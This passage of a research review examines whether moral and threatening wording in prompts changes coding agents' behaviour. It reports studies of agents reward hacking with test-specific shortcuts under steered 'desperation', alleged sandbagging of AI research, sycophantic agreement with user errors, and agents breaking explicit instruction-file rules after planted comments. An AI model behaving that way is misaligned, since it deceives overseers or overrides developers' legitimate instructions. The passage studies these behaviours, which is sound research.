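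The figure of 51 hidden issues with NoPUA contradicts the same table, which gives 33 as the total number of issues found and defines that total as including hidden ones. WUJI concludes from the low total that trust leads an agent to search deeply instead of broadly, but the total can't support any conclusion when it is smaller than the number of hidden issues it is supposed to include.

The significance test has a smaller error. The reported result (W = 45) is possible only if NoPUA did better on all nine problems, but the table shows a tie on one. Eight wins and a tie would still be significant (p = 0.008), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The counting is a bigger worry, because WUJI chose the problems and decided which issues were hidden, without a second person to check those decisions or an independent rating of how serious the issues were.

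The second study is better. It was automated, ran the nine problems five times under each of three conditions, and added a fear prompt with lines like "Deliver excellence or be replaced." The table gives the average per run.

| Outcome | No added prompt | Trust (NoPUA) | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Issues the task described | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Hidden issues | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
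| All issues | 69.0 | 83.0 | 73.8 |

This time the agent found more issues of both kinds with NoPUA, which contradicts the idea that NoPUA trades breadth for depth. The agent did more work, taking about 20 extra steps to find about 10 extra hidden issues. That may be worthwhile in a payment system but not in a weekend project.

WUJI also concludes that fear is "motivationally inert" for AI agents, because the fear prompt brought no significant improvement, but the test it used could not have found one. WUJI used a paired test on five pairs of runs, each made up of a fear run and a run without a prompt. With five pairs, the smallest p value this test can give is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so even a huge effect would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The runs were independent, so there was no reason to pair them. The observed effect of fear on hidden issues was d = 0.57. By the sample size formula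 given earlier, detecting an effect of that size reliably would require about 48 runs per group.

In the direct comparison between trust and fear, the agent took more steps with NoPUA (p = 0.010), but the difference in hidden issues could be due to chance (p = 0.249).

Even the difference in steps may have little to do with trust. NoPUA contains a five-step debugging method, a four-level scheme for thinking about a problem, and instructions to verify assumptions, exhaust the options and take initiative. According to WUJI, the fear prompt makes the same demands for rigour, but the paper describes no comparable method in it. WUJI partly concedes the point when it says that "structure produces rigor". That fits the wording view and resembles the result for the Popper-inspired coding prompt, where the labels alone did as well as the philosophy.

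Most of what looks like a change of character here is probably the agent following instructions. In the first study, the agent went beyond the stated task on all nine problems with NoPUA and on two without it, but NoPUA includes the instruction to "take initiative". The part of NoPUA closest to an ethics prompt is a set of passages drawn from Daoist, Zen and Stoic thought. WUJI didn't test these passages separately, so their effect is unknown.

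### Threats, appeals and duties in generated code

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, ran a much larger test, with wording that combined fewer things at once. They took seven tactics that people use to influence colleagues, such as flattery, asking a personal favour and promising credit, and wrote a few sentences for each, which they placed before the task rather than in a system prompt. A second version of the pressure tactic and a neutral request brought the total to nine conditions. Five open models, most of them from the Llama family, wrote programs for 1,055 contest problems and repairs for 485 real bugs, producing about 180,000 answers in all. The statistical tests used one run per condition.

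The pressure text begins with "I am not asking you; you must complete this task", followed by warnings that the user will be watching and that poor work will have "very negative consequences for you". On the contest problems, this text lowered correctness (d up to 0.25) and raised the number of low-severity warnings (d up to 0.30) from Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns. A d of 0.30 is a small effect. If the counts followed bell curves, it would correspond to a Cliff's delta of about 0.17, and an answer written under pressure would have more warnings than a neutral one in about 58% of pairs.

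On the real bugs, the framing had no detectable effect on correctness (p = 0.45) or security warnings (p = 0.60). The pressure text only made the code slightly longer (d = 0.21). On this evidence, developers working on an existing code base have little reason to fear that a harsh sentence in a prompt will make the code less secure. However, scores on these tasks varied a lot between repeated runs, and the measures of code quality covered only successful repairs.

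Length probably doesn't explain the harm on contest problems. The neutral request is a single sentence, so comparing it with the pressure text can't rule out an effect of length. But the text that promises credit is only about ten words shorter than the pressure text, and it led to significantly fewer security warnings than the pressure text did (p = 0.001), so the threatening content seems to matter.

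It is harder to tell which part of the content matters. The harmful framing combines a command, surveillance, a threat and a demand for the highest possible standard. Deaconu and colleagues describe it as urgency, though it sets no deadline. They suggest that coercive language in training data tends to occur alongside certain styles of response, perhaps hastier ones. Experiments with a "desperate" direction inside a model provide more direct evidence about this mechanism.

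The paper's worked example doesn't help settle the question. The task is to split a string into dictionary words with as few characters left over as possible. Under the neutral request, Llama 3.1 wrote a program that the paper presents as correct, and under pressure it wrote a wrong one. But the neutral program, as printed, is also wrong. Given the string "wxyza" and the words "wxyz" and "yza", it returns two leftover characters, although using "wxyz" leaves only one. The statistical results don't depend on this example, but it doesn't show that the neutral request produced sound reasoning.

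Two of the other tactics resemble ethics prompts more closely than the threats do. One is the "inspirational appeal", defined as an appeal to the values and ideals of the person asked. The version for real bugs expresses concern for users with the words "thousands of people rely on this software to do their work with confidence". Deaconu and colleagues report no significant effect of this text on correctness, security, complexity or length, on either set of tasks.

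This is one of the more useful results on moral instructions because, with about a thousand contest problems and five models, an effect much larger than the one found for pressure would probably have shown up. The version for contest problems also praises "a concise, elegantly structured solution", but the programs did not become detectably shorter or simpler. This counts against the wording view, which predicts that naming a quality changes it. The main limitation is that all five models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, are well behind current coding agents, and each had only one reply in which to act on the appeal.

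The other tactic appeals to duty by telling the model that the task follows from "official policy", a formal agreement and established practice. On contest problems, models wrote more code comments with this text than with the neutral request (p = 0.03). Their answers also handled errors more often in a sample that two researchers labelled by hand, but the sample had only 350 answers across nine conditions, and the researchers drew it from the best and worst scores. The more formal documentation looks like imitation of the prompt's style. A duty to do one's job also differs from a moral duty to other people.

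Explaining to an agent who relies on the software seems harmless, while threatening it with consequences may do some harm. Some ethics prompts do both, for instance by warning that careless work has ruined lives and that the agent will answer for the next mistake. If such a prompt made code worse, the threat would be a more likely cause than the concern for others.

### Unreviewed work and shared responsibility

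Facts about a task's purpose can change an agent's effort, even when they come with no stated values or threats. In late November 2026, users on the social network X accused Claude of sabotaging research on other AI models. Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, based a simpler experiment on this accusation. The experiment kept the model and task fixed and varied only what the agent learned about how its code would be used.

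According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), the first version of the study covered 295 sessions of Claude Code with Opus 5.5. In some sessions, the agent received only the task. In others, it also received a note that the code would become training data for a new model. In a third group, the note added that no human would review the output. The agent had to either write faster kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) or find a planted bug in a training run for nanoGPT, a small language model.

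In Du's first kernel experiment, the share of tasks on which the kernel compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and beat the standard version fell from 0.92 without a note to 0.69 with the full note, a drop of 25%. Measures of how much work each session took rose by 42% to 62%. When Du repeated the experiment on 36 new model designs, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, with a 95% interval from −25% to +11%, according to Du's page as quoted in らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026). The notes may therefore have made the kernels worse or better, or had no effect.

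The extra work was more consistent. With a limit of 60 minutes per session, the full note increased time by 25% and turns by 22%, while pass rates were similar. On the nanoGPT task, turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7 per session, but the sessions took about as long as before and every one found the same fix. That task was too easy to reveal a loss of quality, but it shows that the agent can take more steps without achieving more.

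Du points out that an agent that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would normally do less work, not more. This is evidence against the accusation of sandbagging, but it isn't decisive, because an agent could also obstruct a project by wasting time on it. Du suggests that the agent may spend the extra time checking its work, but does not settle on an explanation.

It is unclear whether the extra turns count as spillover. The notes don't ask for them, but they do give a conscientious worker a reason to check twice, since errors in training data can spread into a new model and no reviewer will catch them. The steering view could explain the extra turns through values the model already has from training, and the shared-character view through the kind of person who takes more care when unsupervised. The added sentences may also have prompted more activity whatever they said. Du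 compared notes with no notes and had no placebo, such as an equally long remark about the history of graphics chips. This is a serious possibility because the harmless biographies that Gupta and colleagues added to coding problems also shifted results, in opposite directions for two models.

Working alongside other agents seems to have the opposite effect. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

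Together with Du's result, this suggests that an agent's carefulness depends partly on who else it expects to check the work. The comparison is loose, because the experiments used different tasks and measured different things. The teams study has a more practical implication for people who write ethics prompts. A paragraph telling every agent in a team to act responsibly doesn't specify which of them should stop a bad release, whereas appointing a safety lead gives one agent that job. The safer behaviour that follows is the intended effect of the assignment rather than evidence of spillover, but it does indicate that a specific role can succeed where agents' general urging of one another fails.

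### When a written rule conflicts with security or privacy

Deference is harder to judge than effort, because following an instruction is usually what the developer wants. It becomes a fault only when the agent has good reason to think the instruction is wrong. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) created such cases by placing a strict rule in an AGENTS.md file and filling the code comments with arguments against it.

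In one project, the file required the agent to send complete user records to an analytics system with anonymisation switched off, on the stated grounds that a data agreement authorised this. The code contained comments in favour of privacy, ranging from casual advice from colleagues to a notice that outside auditors had found raw personal data and that everyone must anonymise it immediately. In a reversed version of the project, the file required anonymised records, and the comments were complaints that removing personal details had made the models less accurate.

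Two other projects followed the same plan. One set convenience against security by requiring the agent to write passwords into the source code. The other set speed against security by forbidding it to recheck a user's login before a payment. The researchers also ran every version without the hostile comments. Each version had ten runs on each of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and each run had 12 coding requests in random order. After every request, a simple text search checked whether the code obeyed the rule.

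GPT-5 mini gave the clearest results. It always sent the full user records, as the file required, when there were no comments, but broke that rule almost every time when comments raised privacy. When told to skip the login check, it complied at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It rarely broke a privacy or security rule in favour of utility, convenience or speed. Haiku showed the same asymmetry for user records and passwords, though it rarely broke the rule about login checks.

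Grok, by contrast, mostly kept to the rules that opposed security, but when the file required privacy and the comments called for useful data, it sometimes sent the raw records and said it was doing so "without anonymization". The direction of the drift therefore depends on the model, probably on its training. Saebo and colleagues suggest that weaker safety training may explain Grok's behavior.

The study shows that a moral consideration can override an explicit technical rule. This isn't spillover as defined here, because privacy and security have moral content, and the files contained no moral instructions. On the steering view, values settle what the developer has left open. These developers left nothing open and repeated the rule with separate examples for a dozen modules, yet some agents still broke it. If a moral paragraph at the top of the file had a similar effect to the comments,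 it could make an agent less deferential to the instructions below it, but this is a guess because the study didn't test such a paragraph.

Part of the effect may also come from deference to authority rather than from values. A comment in capital letters that cites the legal department reads like a newer instruction from someone senior, and an employee who found it might well follow it. Arguments for security can draw on laws and breaches, while arguments for speed have to rely on something like a 150-millisecond delay. The comments on the two sides may therefore not have been equally persuasive, which would look like a difference in the models' values.

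In the password project, the text search counted code as a violation if the required password was missing, even if the agent had only forgotten it. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke this rule increasingly often without any hostile comments. A second language model, which looked for signs of intent, found no deliberate violations there, so these may have been ordinary lapses. The search and the second model agreed closely on GPT-5 mini's refusal to skip the login check, so that result deserves the most confidence.

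Abandoning a rule to protect users is sometimes the right choice for an agent. But anyone who can write comments in a project can stop an agent from following a legitimate order by inventing a security concern. A developer who wants an ethics prompt to cover such conflicts might do better to tell the agent to report them than to let it settle them silently in the code.

### Outdated files and needless changes

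Agents can also be too obedient. In an October 2026 experiment, agents followed stale instruction files, which no longer matched the project, in 90.1% of choices, but adding a single sentence reversed the tendency. A single sentence could likewise confound a test of an ethics prompt. If a long paragraph about honesty and care also says "check that these notes still match the code", that instruction alone could explain why an agent stops following outdated notes.

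A request, like a file, can mislead an agent by implying that there is something to do. A developer who asks an agent to refactor a module implies that it needs refactoring. If the module is already clean, the agent can say so, or it can rename a few variables and split a function in two. If the developer repeats the request, the agent may make more changes, and a person has to review each one. The agent isn't obviously at fault, because the developer asked for the refactoring.

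*coding agents arent broken the instructions are* (2026), a commentary on research into agents' tendency to make changes, argues that agents usually act when the wording of the task implies that action is required. It recommends replacing "Fix this bug" with a request to evaluate the issue and decide whether any change is warranted, a rewording that needs no moral language.

An ethics prompt could either increase or reduce needless changes, because it usually asks for both honesty, which gives the agent a reason to say that the code is fine, and helpfulness, which gives it a reason to produce something. The practical instruction is therefore safer for a developer who wants to avoid needless changes. For a researcher, clean code would make a good test case, because the correct answer is known in advance and leaving the code alone harms nobody.

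### Warmth and agreement with errors

The best reason to expect an ethics prompt to increase deference comes from research on warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested five models trained to give warmer answers. Their error rates on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. They were also more sycophantic, in that they were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

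The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so training had not simply damaged them. Models trained in the same way to be cold did not become less reliable, which suggests that warmth rather than the extra training caused the drop in reliability.

The shared-character view predicts this result if warmth and agreeableness go together in the model. The training examples only showed a kinder manner, and nobody asked the models to confirm false beliefs, but the content of their answers changed too. The result is harder to explain on the wording view, because the qualities that got worse were not the ones named in the training.

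When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training it in, reliability also fell, but the effect appeared weaker and was less consistent across models. A warm character therefore seems to make models agree with errors, clearly when it comes from training and less dependably when it comes from a prompt.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to coding. A coding agent that accepts a user's wrong diagnosis of a bug will often see its fix fail, so good tests should limit the damage in a way that isn't possible for medical questions. Tests would help less with design questions, such as whether to write a second retry loop when the project already has one, because both versions pass. Worried users are also less common in bug reports than in conversations about health, although some do write things like "this is down in production and I'm going to lose my job."

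Warmth is also only one part of most ethics prompts. Many include instructions to be honest, and under Anthropic's constitution Claude should voice disagreement before doing what the user has asked. An instruction to be honest may offset an instruction to be kind, so their combined effect can't be predicted from a finding about warmth alone. A prompt that contains only instructions to be empathetic and encouraging carries more risk.

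A researcher could test whether warmth makes a coding agent more deferential by comparing how often OpenAI's friendly and pragmatic Codex personalities agree with a user who confidently blames the wrong function for a bug. Adding one sentence about candour to the friendly version would then show whether asking for honesty can offset the effect of warmth.

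## Whether moral character and other traits are linked inside models

Training models to be warmer also made them agree with more errors, which the shared-character view predicts if warmth and agreeableness are linked inside the model. Behaviour alone can't establish such a link, because other mechanisms could produce the same answers. Researchers can look for a link more directly by recording and altering a model's internal activity while it works. Most of these experiments use small models, and very few involve code, so they are better evidence of how an ethics prompt might cause spillover than of whether it does.

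### Finding a direction and pushing along it

For every token it reads, a language model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of such lists, much as north-east is a direction on a map. To find a direction for moral goodness, a researcher runs the model on texts about good deeds and texts about bad deeds, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts:

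d = (average on good deeds) − (average on bad deeds)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as first-person narration, mostly cancels out.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 2) for sentences about good deeds and (−1, −1) for sentences about bad ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the moral direction, scaled to length 1, is u = (0.8, 0.6). A new sentence with activations h = (2, 1) then has a position of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 along that direction.

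Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, h + αu, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the direction instead, the researcher subtracts the sentence's position along it:

h − 2.2u = (0.24, −0.32)

The sentence's position along this direction is now zero, so the direction no longer carries any moral information about it. Subtracting twice as much instead gives (−1.52, −1.64), whose position is −2.2. The sign has flipped, so a good deed now registers as an equally bad one.

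Entanglement means that the directions for two traits overlap. If agreeableness had the direction (1, 0) in this model, one step along the moral direction would also move the activations 0.8 of a step towards agreeableness. This fraction is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An ethics prompt that moved such a model along its moral direction would also make it more agreeable, even if the prompt didn't mention agreement.

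The method's main weakness is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones. Good deeds are more pleasant to read about than bad ones, so a "moral" direction may partly represent pleasantness. Careful researchers therefore check that a direction predicts people's moral ratings of new texts and does not track unrelated properties, such as the size of animals.

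### Good deeds and good grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that moral goodness is entangled with something unrelated. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

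Many open models mixed up grammar and morality. When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, which people rated 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean-water projects that contains a mistake ("retirement saving") and that people rated only 4.95.

In another test, the sentences mentioned a background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and the models rated economic value. The table shows correlations for some of the models.

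| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

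The grammar result is more convincing than the price result. The paper describes the models as rating the economic value of each sentence, and a model could reasonably take that to include the action. Funding a water project is worth more than stealing a patient's medication, regardless of the briefcase used. No people answered the price question, so it isn't clear that they would have ignored the action either.

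The bottom three rows matter most for coding agents. The strongest models in the table distinguished the qualities almost perfectly, and one of them, Kimi K2.5, is open, so the difference isn't simply between open and closed models. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap persists inside strong models and that later processing corrects for it, because OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, also mixed up the qualities. But these are separate models, and OpenAI's barely registered grammar (0.14), so their results are weak evidence about what happens inside GPT-5.4.

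Cho and colleagues built a moral direction inside the open models from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones, and built directions for grammar and price in the same way. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. Positions along the moral and price directions had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, which doesn't fit the idea of a single "good" direction for everything.

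Flipping the moral direction made the other ratings more accurate. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings improved too. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with those ratings. The researchers flipped the direction because removing it had no reliable effect, even on moral ratings. The paper leaves open why flipping helped, rather than replacing a bias in favour of good deeds with one against them. Perhaps the reversed signal at one layer cancelled the moral information that other layers still carried.

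Moral content also affected ratings of grammar and price, while grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings. The first effect is the relevant one for an ethics prompt, which adds moral content and may change technical judgments. A model that confuses moral goodness with other kinds of goodness might also confuse it with code quality, and rate a clean function lower because it belongs to a payday lender's website. A researcher could test this by asking an agent to rate the same function with different comments about what the company does.

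### Desperation and cheating on code

The best-known steering experiment with programming tasks concerns emotions, not morals. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes distorted the results.

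The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, a function had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model wrote a correct solution, but it was too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

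Steering showed that this activity helped cause the cheating. Pushing towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, and pushing towards "calm" reduced it. Pushing away from "calm" produced capitalised outbursts in the model's text. Pushing towards "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but sometimes with no visible emotion in the reasoning. A developer who reads an agent's notes for signs of stress could therefore miss the problem.

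This may explain why threatening prompts made code worse on contest problems. A threat might activate the "desperate" direction, which then encourages shortcuts. Nobody has measured that direction while a coding agent works under a threat, so we don't know whether threats activate it. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion directions mostly follow the passage the model is currently reading or writing, rather than holding a lasting mood. A harsh sentence in a system prompt may therefore have little influence forty turns later, unless something in the task brings it up again.

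A task can have the same effect as a threat. In one coding session, the "desperate" direction became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. A long ethics prompt that the harness resends on every turn uses up the budget faster, so even a gently worded one could in principle make an agent more inclined to cut corners. This is a guess, but experimenters could test it by measuring that direction under a long moral text and an equally long placebo.

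*Breaking Bad* (2026) suggests that more than emotion may be involved. Pushing the model away from a direction for a task going badly reduced cheating more than pushing it away from "desperate" did, while a random direction made no difference. The researchers split the direction into a part that emotion directions could account for and a remainder about the state of the task, and both parts affected cheating. Some of what looks like a desperate character may therefore be the model's estimate of its chances of success.

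Emotion directions have had much less effect on skill than on cheating. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), an agent attempted security challenges while researchers steered its emotions. "Calm" raised the score by 6.4 percentage points in the first run, but the gain shrank to 2.1 points over ten runs. "Desperate" raised it by 2.0 points, even though it partly opposes "calm" inside the model (cosine −0.41). Both gains could be due to chance. "Patient" is very similar to "calm" (cosine 0.86), yet it added only 0.4 points. The similarity between two directions was therefore a poor guide to their effects on this work.

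There is a separate dispute about whether these patterns amount to emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for calling them functional emotions, because they change the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Spillover doesn't depend on whether the patterns are emotions, and a direction that changes how often an agent cheats matters to developers either way.

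### How far a push on one value moves another

A single number can summarise how cleanly an intervention works. The entanglement ratio divides the unintended shift by the intended one:

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

If a push moves a model 0.5 units along the intended scale and 0.4 units along a second scale, the ratio E is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A ratio of 0 means there is no side effect, and a ratio of 1 means the side effect is as large as the intended one. The ratio uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the model moved up or down on the second scale.

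Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, measured how much steering a model on one cultural scale also moved it on another. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The models chose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. On average, the shift on the other scale was 0.72 times as large as the shift on the steered scale for Llama, 0.77 times for Gemma and 0.81 times for Qwen.

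These values are also related in people, with a correlation of 0.474 between the two scales across countries, so a model trained on human text should link them to some extent. If the scales used comparable units, that correlation would correspond to a shift of about 0.47 on one for each unit on the other. The models' ratios are higher, but the units may not be comparable enough for the difference to mean much. A developer can't adjust one value and assume the other won't change, though the link isn't necessarily a defect.

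A system prompt made the steering somewhat more precise. When Dang and colleagues added a detailed description of a person from the target country, the ratio fell to 0.53 for Llama, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. In workplace dilemmas, though, the ratio stayed between 0.80 and 0.89. All three models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and none of the dilemmas involved code.

The values that Liang and colleagues put in their prompts are linked too. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built directions for 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's theory and compared their arrangement with his circle. The best-matching method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. When a method reproduced the circle well, steering one value with it also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

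The correlation fell to 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. Coding agents run on models trained this way, so links between their values may be looser than the base model suggests. However, larger models matched the circle better, which suggests tighter links. The study asked models to pick between answers that did or didn't express a value, so it doesn't show whether pushing a model towards concern for others would change an algorithm it writes.

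### Reasoning holds up better than manners

It is less surprising for a model's values to affect its other values than to affect its skills. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of side effect. The study used five steering methods to make three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters refuse fewer harmful requests, make up fewer facts or show less demographic bias. It then measured how much the models' other values and skills changed.

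Performance on reasoning questions changed by less than 2% on average in every case. Moral judgments, political views and social behaviours such as flattery and uncritical agreement with users changed the most, by more than 10% on average on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. If ethics prompts act on the same internal links, this pattern suggests that they are more likely to change how much a model defers to users than how well it solves problems.

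The 2% figure somewhat understates the side effects, because the researchers discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled for two of the three targets. Another limitation is that the main comparison tested reasoning with multiple-choice science questions. A model's choice of program structure can change even if it still answers those questions correctly, since a design problem has many acceptable answers.

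The side effects differed between models in ways that are hard to explain by a shared human-like character. Steering against made-up facts moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. Weakening refusal made Llama's moral judgments much worse but barely changed Qwen's. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models represent many concepts in a limited number of dimensions, so steering along one direction also disturbs unrelated concepts nearby. That overlap would come from how models store concepts, not from which traits go together in people.

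Steering experiments need a control, an equally strong push in a random direction, to separate a meaningful link from accidental damage. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) included this control in *Echoes of Deeds*. They built a direction from stories about a character's past good deeds and used it to steer eight small models making unrelated moral choices. In one of these choices, a character receives €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Steering in this direction raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by up to 16.4.

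Moral steering lowered scores on six general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and common sense by 0.92% on average, while steering in random directions at the same strength lowered them by 0.95%. So the small loss came from disturbing the models at all, and the moral content had no detectable additional effect. Dang and colleagues found larger losses on a knowledge test, 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points when they steered without a prompt, but they didn't compare against random directions and so can't attribute the loss to values.

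The −0.92% is limited evidence about engineering because none of the six tests involves programming. It also averages pushes towards and away from goodness, so equal and opposite effects on a score would cancel out. An experimenter who cares about spillover should report the two directions separately.

### What training adds

The most dramatic evidence of links between code and morals comes from training. The models that turned hostile after learning to write insecure code are an example of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026. Cho and colleagues cite later studies that appear to trace such models' varied misbehaviour to a shared set of internal directions. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training flips one or more entangled directions for value, but they haven't yet tested this.

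This shows that code can influence a model's moral character, but an ethics prompt would need morals to influence code. The interference between morals and grammar went only one way, so it isn't safe to assume that a link between code and morals works equally well in both directions.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues extended steering to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues warn that steering a surface behaviour such as politeness might suppress honesty or increase conformity. Persona vectors would be just as useful for measuring the effects of ethics prompts. Before an agent writes any code, a researcher could record how far a paragraph about kindness moves it along the directions for empathy, honesty and flattery. A shift towards flattery would be an early warning of deference.

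### What behaviour reveals about the inside, and the reverse

If an agent writes plainer code when its instruction file asks it to be considerate, there are at least two possible explanations. On the shared-character view, considerateness and writing plain code are linked in the model. The agent may instead have inferred what the developer wants, since someone who writes about consideration probably likes code that colleagues can read. That inference doesn't require any link between the agent's own traits. Claude Opus's refusals to write code as Linnea the librarian can also be explained in either way, since a user who asks for a librarian may want a librarian's answer.

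*Steering Geometry* compared steering methods that derive a direction from the model's activations with methods that search for a direction that makes the model give the desired answers. Both kinds changed the target value about equally well, but only the directions derived from activations reflected how values relate to each other. The others showed no significant match with Schwartz's circle. Two models could therefore give equally considerate answers even if considerateness were linked to other values in only one of them.

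One way to separate the explanations is to change whom the moral text is about. An instruction file could present the same paragraph about kindness either as guidance for the agent or as a description of a former colleague, with no hint that the developer agrees with it. If only the guidance changes the code, it becomes more likely that the agent is inferring what the developer wants. If the description changes it too, the cause is probably a looser association. La Cava and Tagarelli ran a similar test on models' moral choices. Attributing the good or bad deeds to a different person weakened the effect in four of the eight models, but someone else's deeds still shifted choices in three.

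An internal link doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour, because a model can contain information that doesn't influence what it does next. In one of La Cava and Tagarelli's models, OLMo 2 7B, the activations showed fairly reliably whether a character had a good or a neutral past. But reading about the good past raised the chance of a moral choice by only 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. In seven of the eight models, the layer where moral history was easiest to read wasn't the one the researchers had selected for steering.

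Steering experiments can also overstate the effect of a prompt. In seven of the eight models, steering along the moral direction changed choices more than reading about good deeds did. A coding agent also gets feedback that a model answering a dilemma doesn't. If kindness is linked to caution, an agent might start with a conservative algorithm but replace it after seeing a poor score, and the link wouldn't show in the final program.

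### Steering an agent while it designs

No published experiment seems to have steered or removed a moral direction in a model while it worked on a design as an agent, and then examined the resulting design. The studies above suggest how to run one. The researcher would need an open-weight model that can program well enough to improve a solution over several rounds. The moral direction should be derived from texts that don't mention software, so that it doesn't include engineering advice.

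One part of the experiment would use no moral text at all. The agent would work on an open-ended task such as the fishing-net problem under five conditions:

- no steering
- a push towards moral goodness
- a push away from it
- an equally strong push in a random direction
- an equally strong push towards something pleasant but not moral, such as good weather

The random push controls for general disturbance, and the pleasant push controls for mood. La Cava and Tagarelli used a similar control for mood and found that their moral direction usually affected moral choices more than the control did. The experiment would measure the algorithm family, the number of distinct methods the agent tried, the length of the program and the held-out score.

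Steering any model's activations strongly enough will change its code, if only by making the code incoherent. The researcher should therefore first measure how far an ordinary ethics paragraph moves the activations along the moral direction, and then steer by that amount. Otherwise the experiment would show what steering can do, but not what a developer's prompt is likely to do.

Another part would test whether a real prompt has its effect through the moral direction. The agent would receive either a moral paragraph or a placebo of equal length, and the researcher would test each prompt with the moral direction intact and with it removed. Before the experiment, the researcher would have to confirm that removal weakens the model's moral ratings, since it didn't do so reliably in Cho and colleagues' study. Removing a random direction would again serve as a control.

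| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The paragraph changes the design, but not once the moral direction is gone | The moral direction carries the effect |
| The paragraph changes the design with or without the direction | The agent infers the developer's wishes or follows the wording, or the removal was incomplete |
| Steering changes the design, but the paragraph doesn't | The link exists, but the prompt moves the model too little |
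| Neither changes the design | Any link is too weak to matter on this task |

Even the result in the top row would leave some doubt, because removing the moral direction might stop the agent from understanding the paragraph, so it couldn't infer the developer's wishes either. The researcher could check this by asking the agent, after the removal, to explain what the paragraph asks for. If it can still explain this accurately while its designs have gone back to normal, the case for a link is much stronger.

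Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 runs per condition by the earlier sample-size formula, or 315 runs for the five steering conditions. Outside researchers could do this with an open model, but they can't alter the activations of Claude or GPT models, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have to run the experiment on their own agents.

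## Whether spillover is desirable and who should choose it

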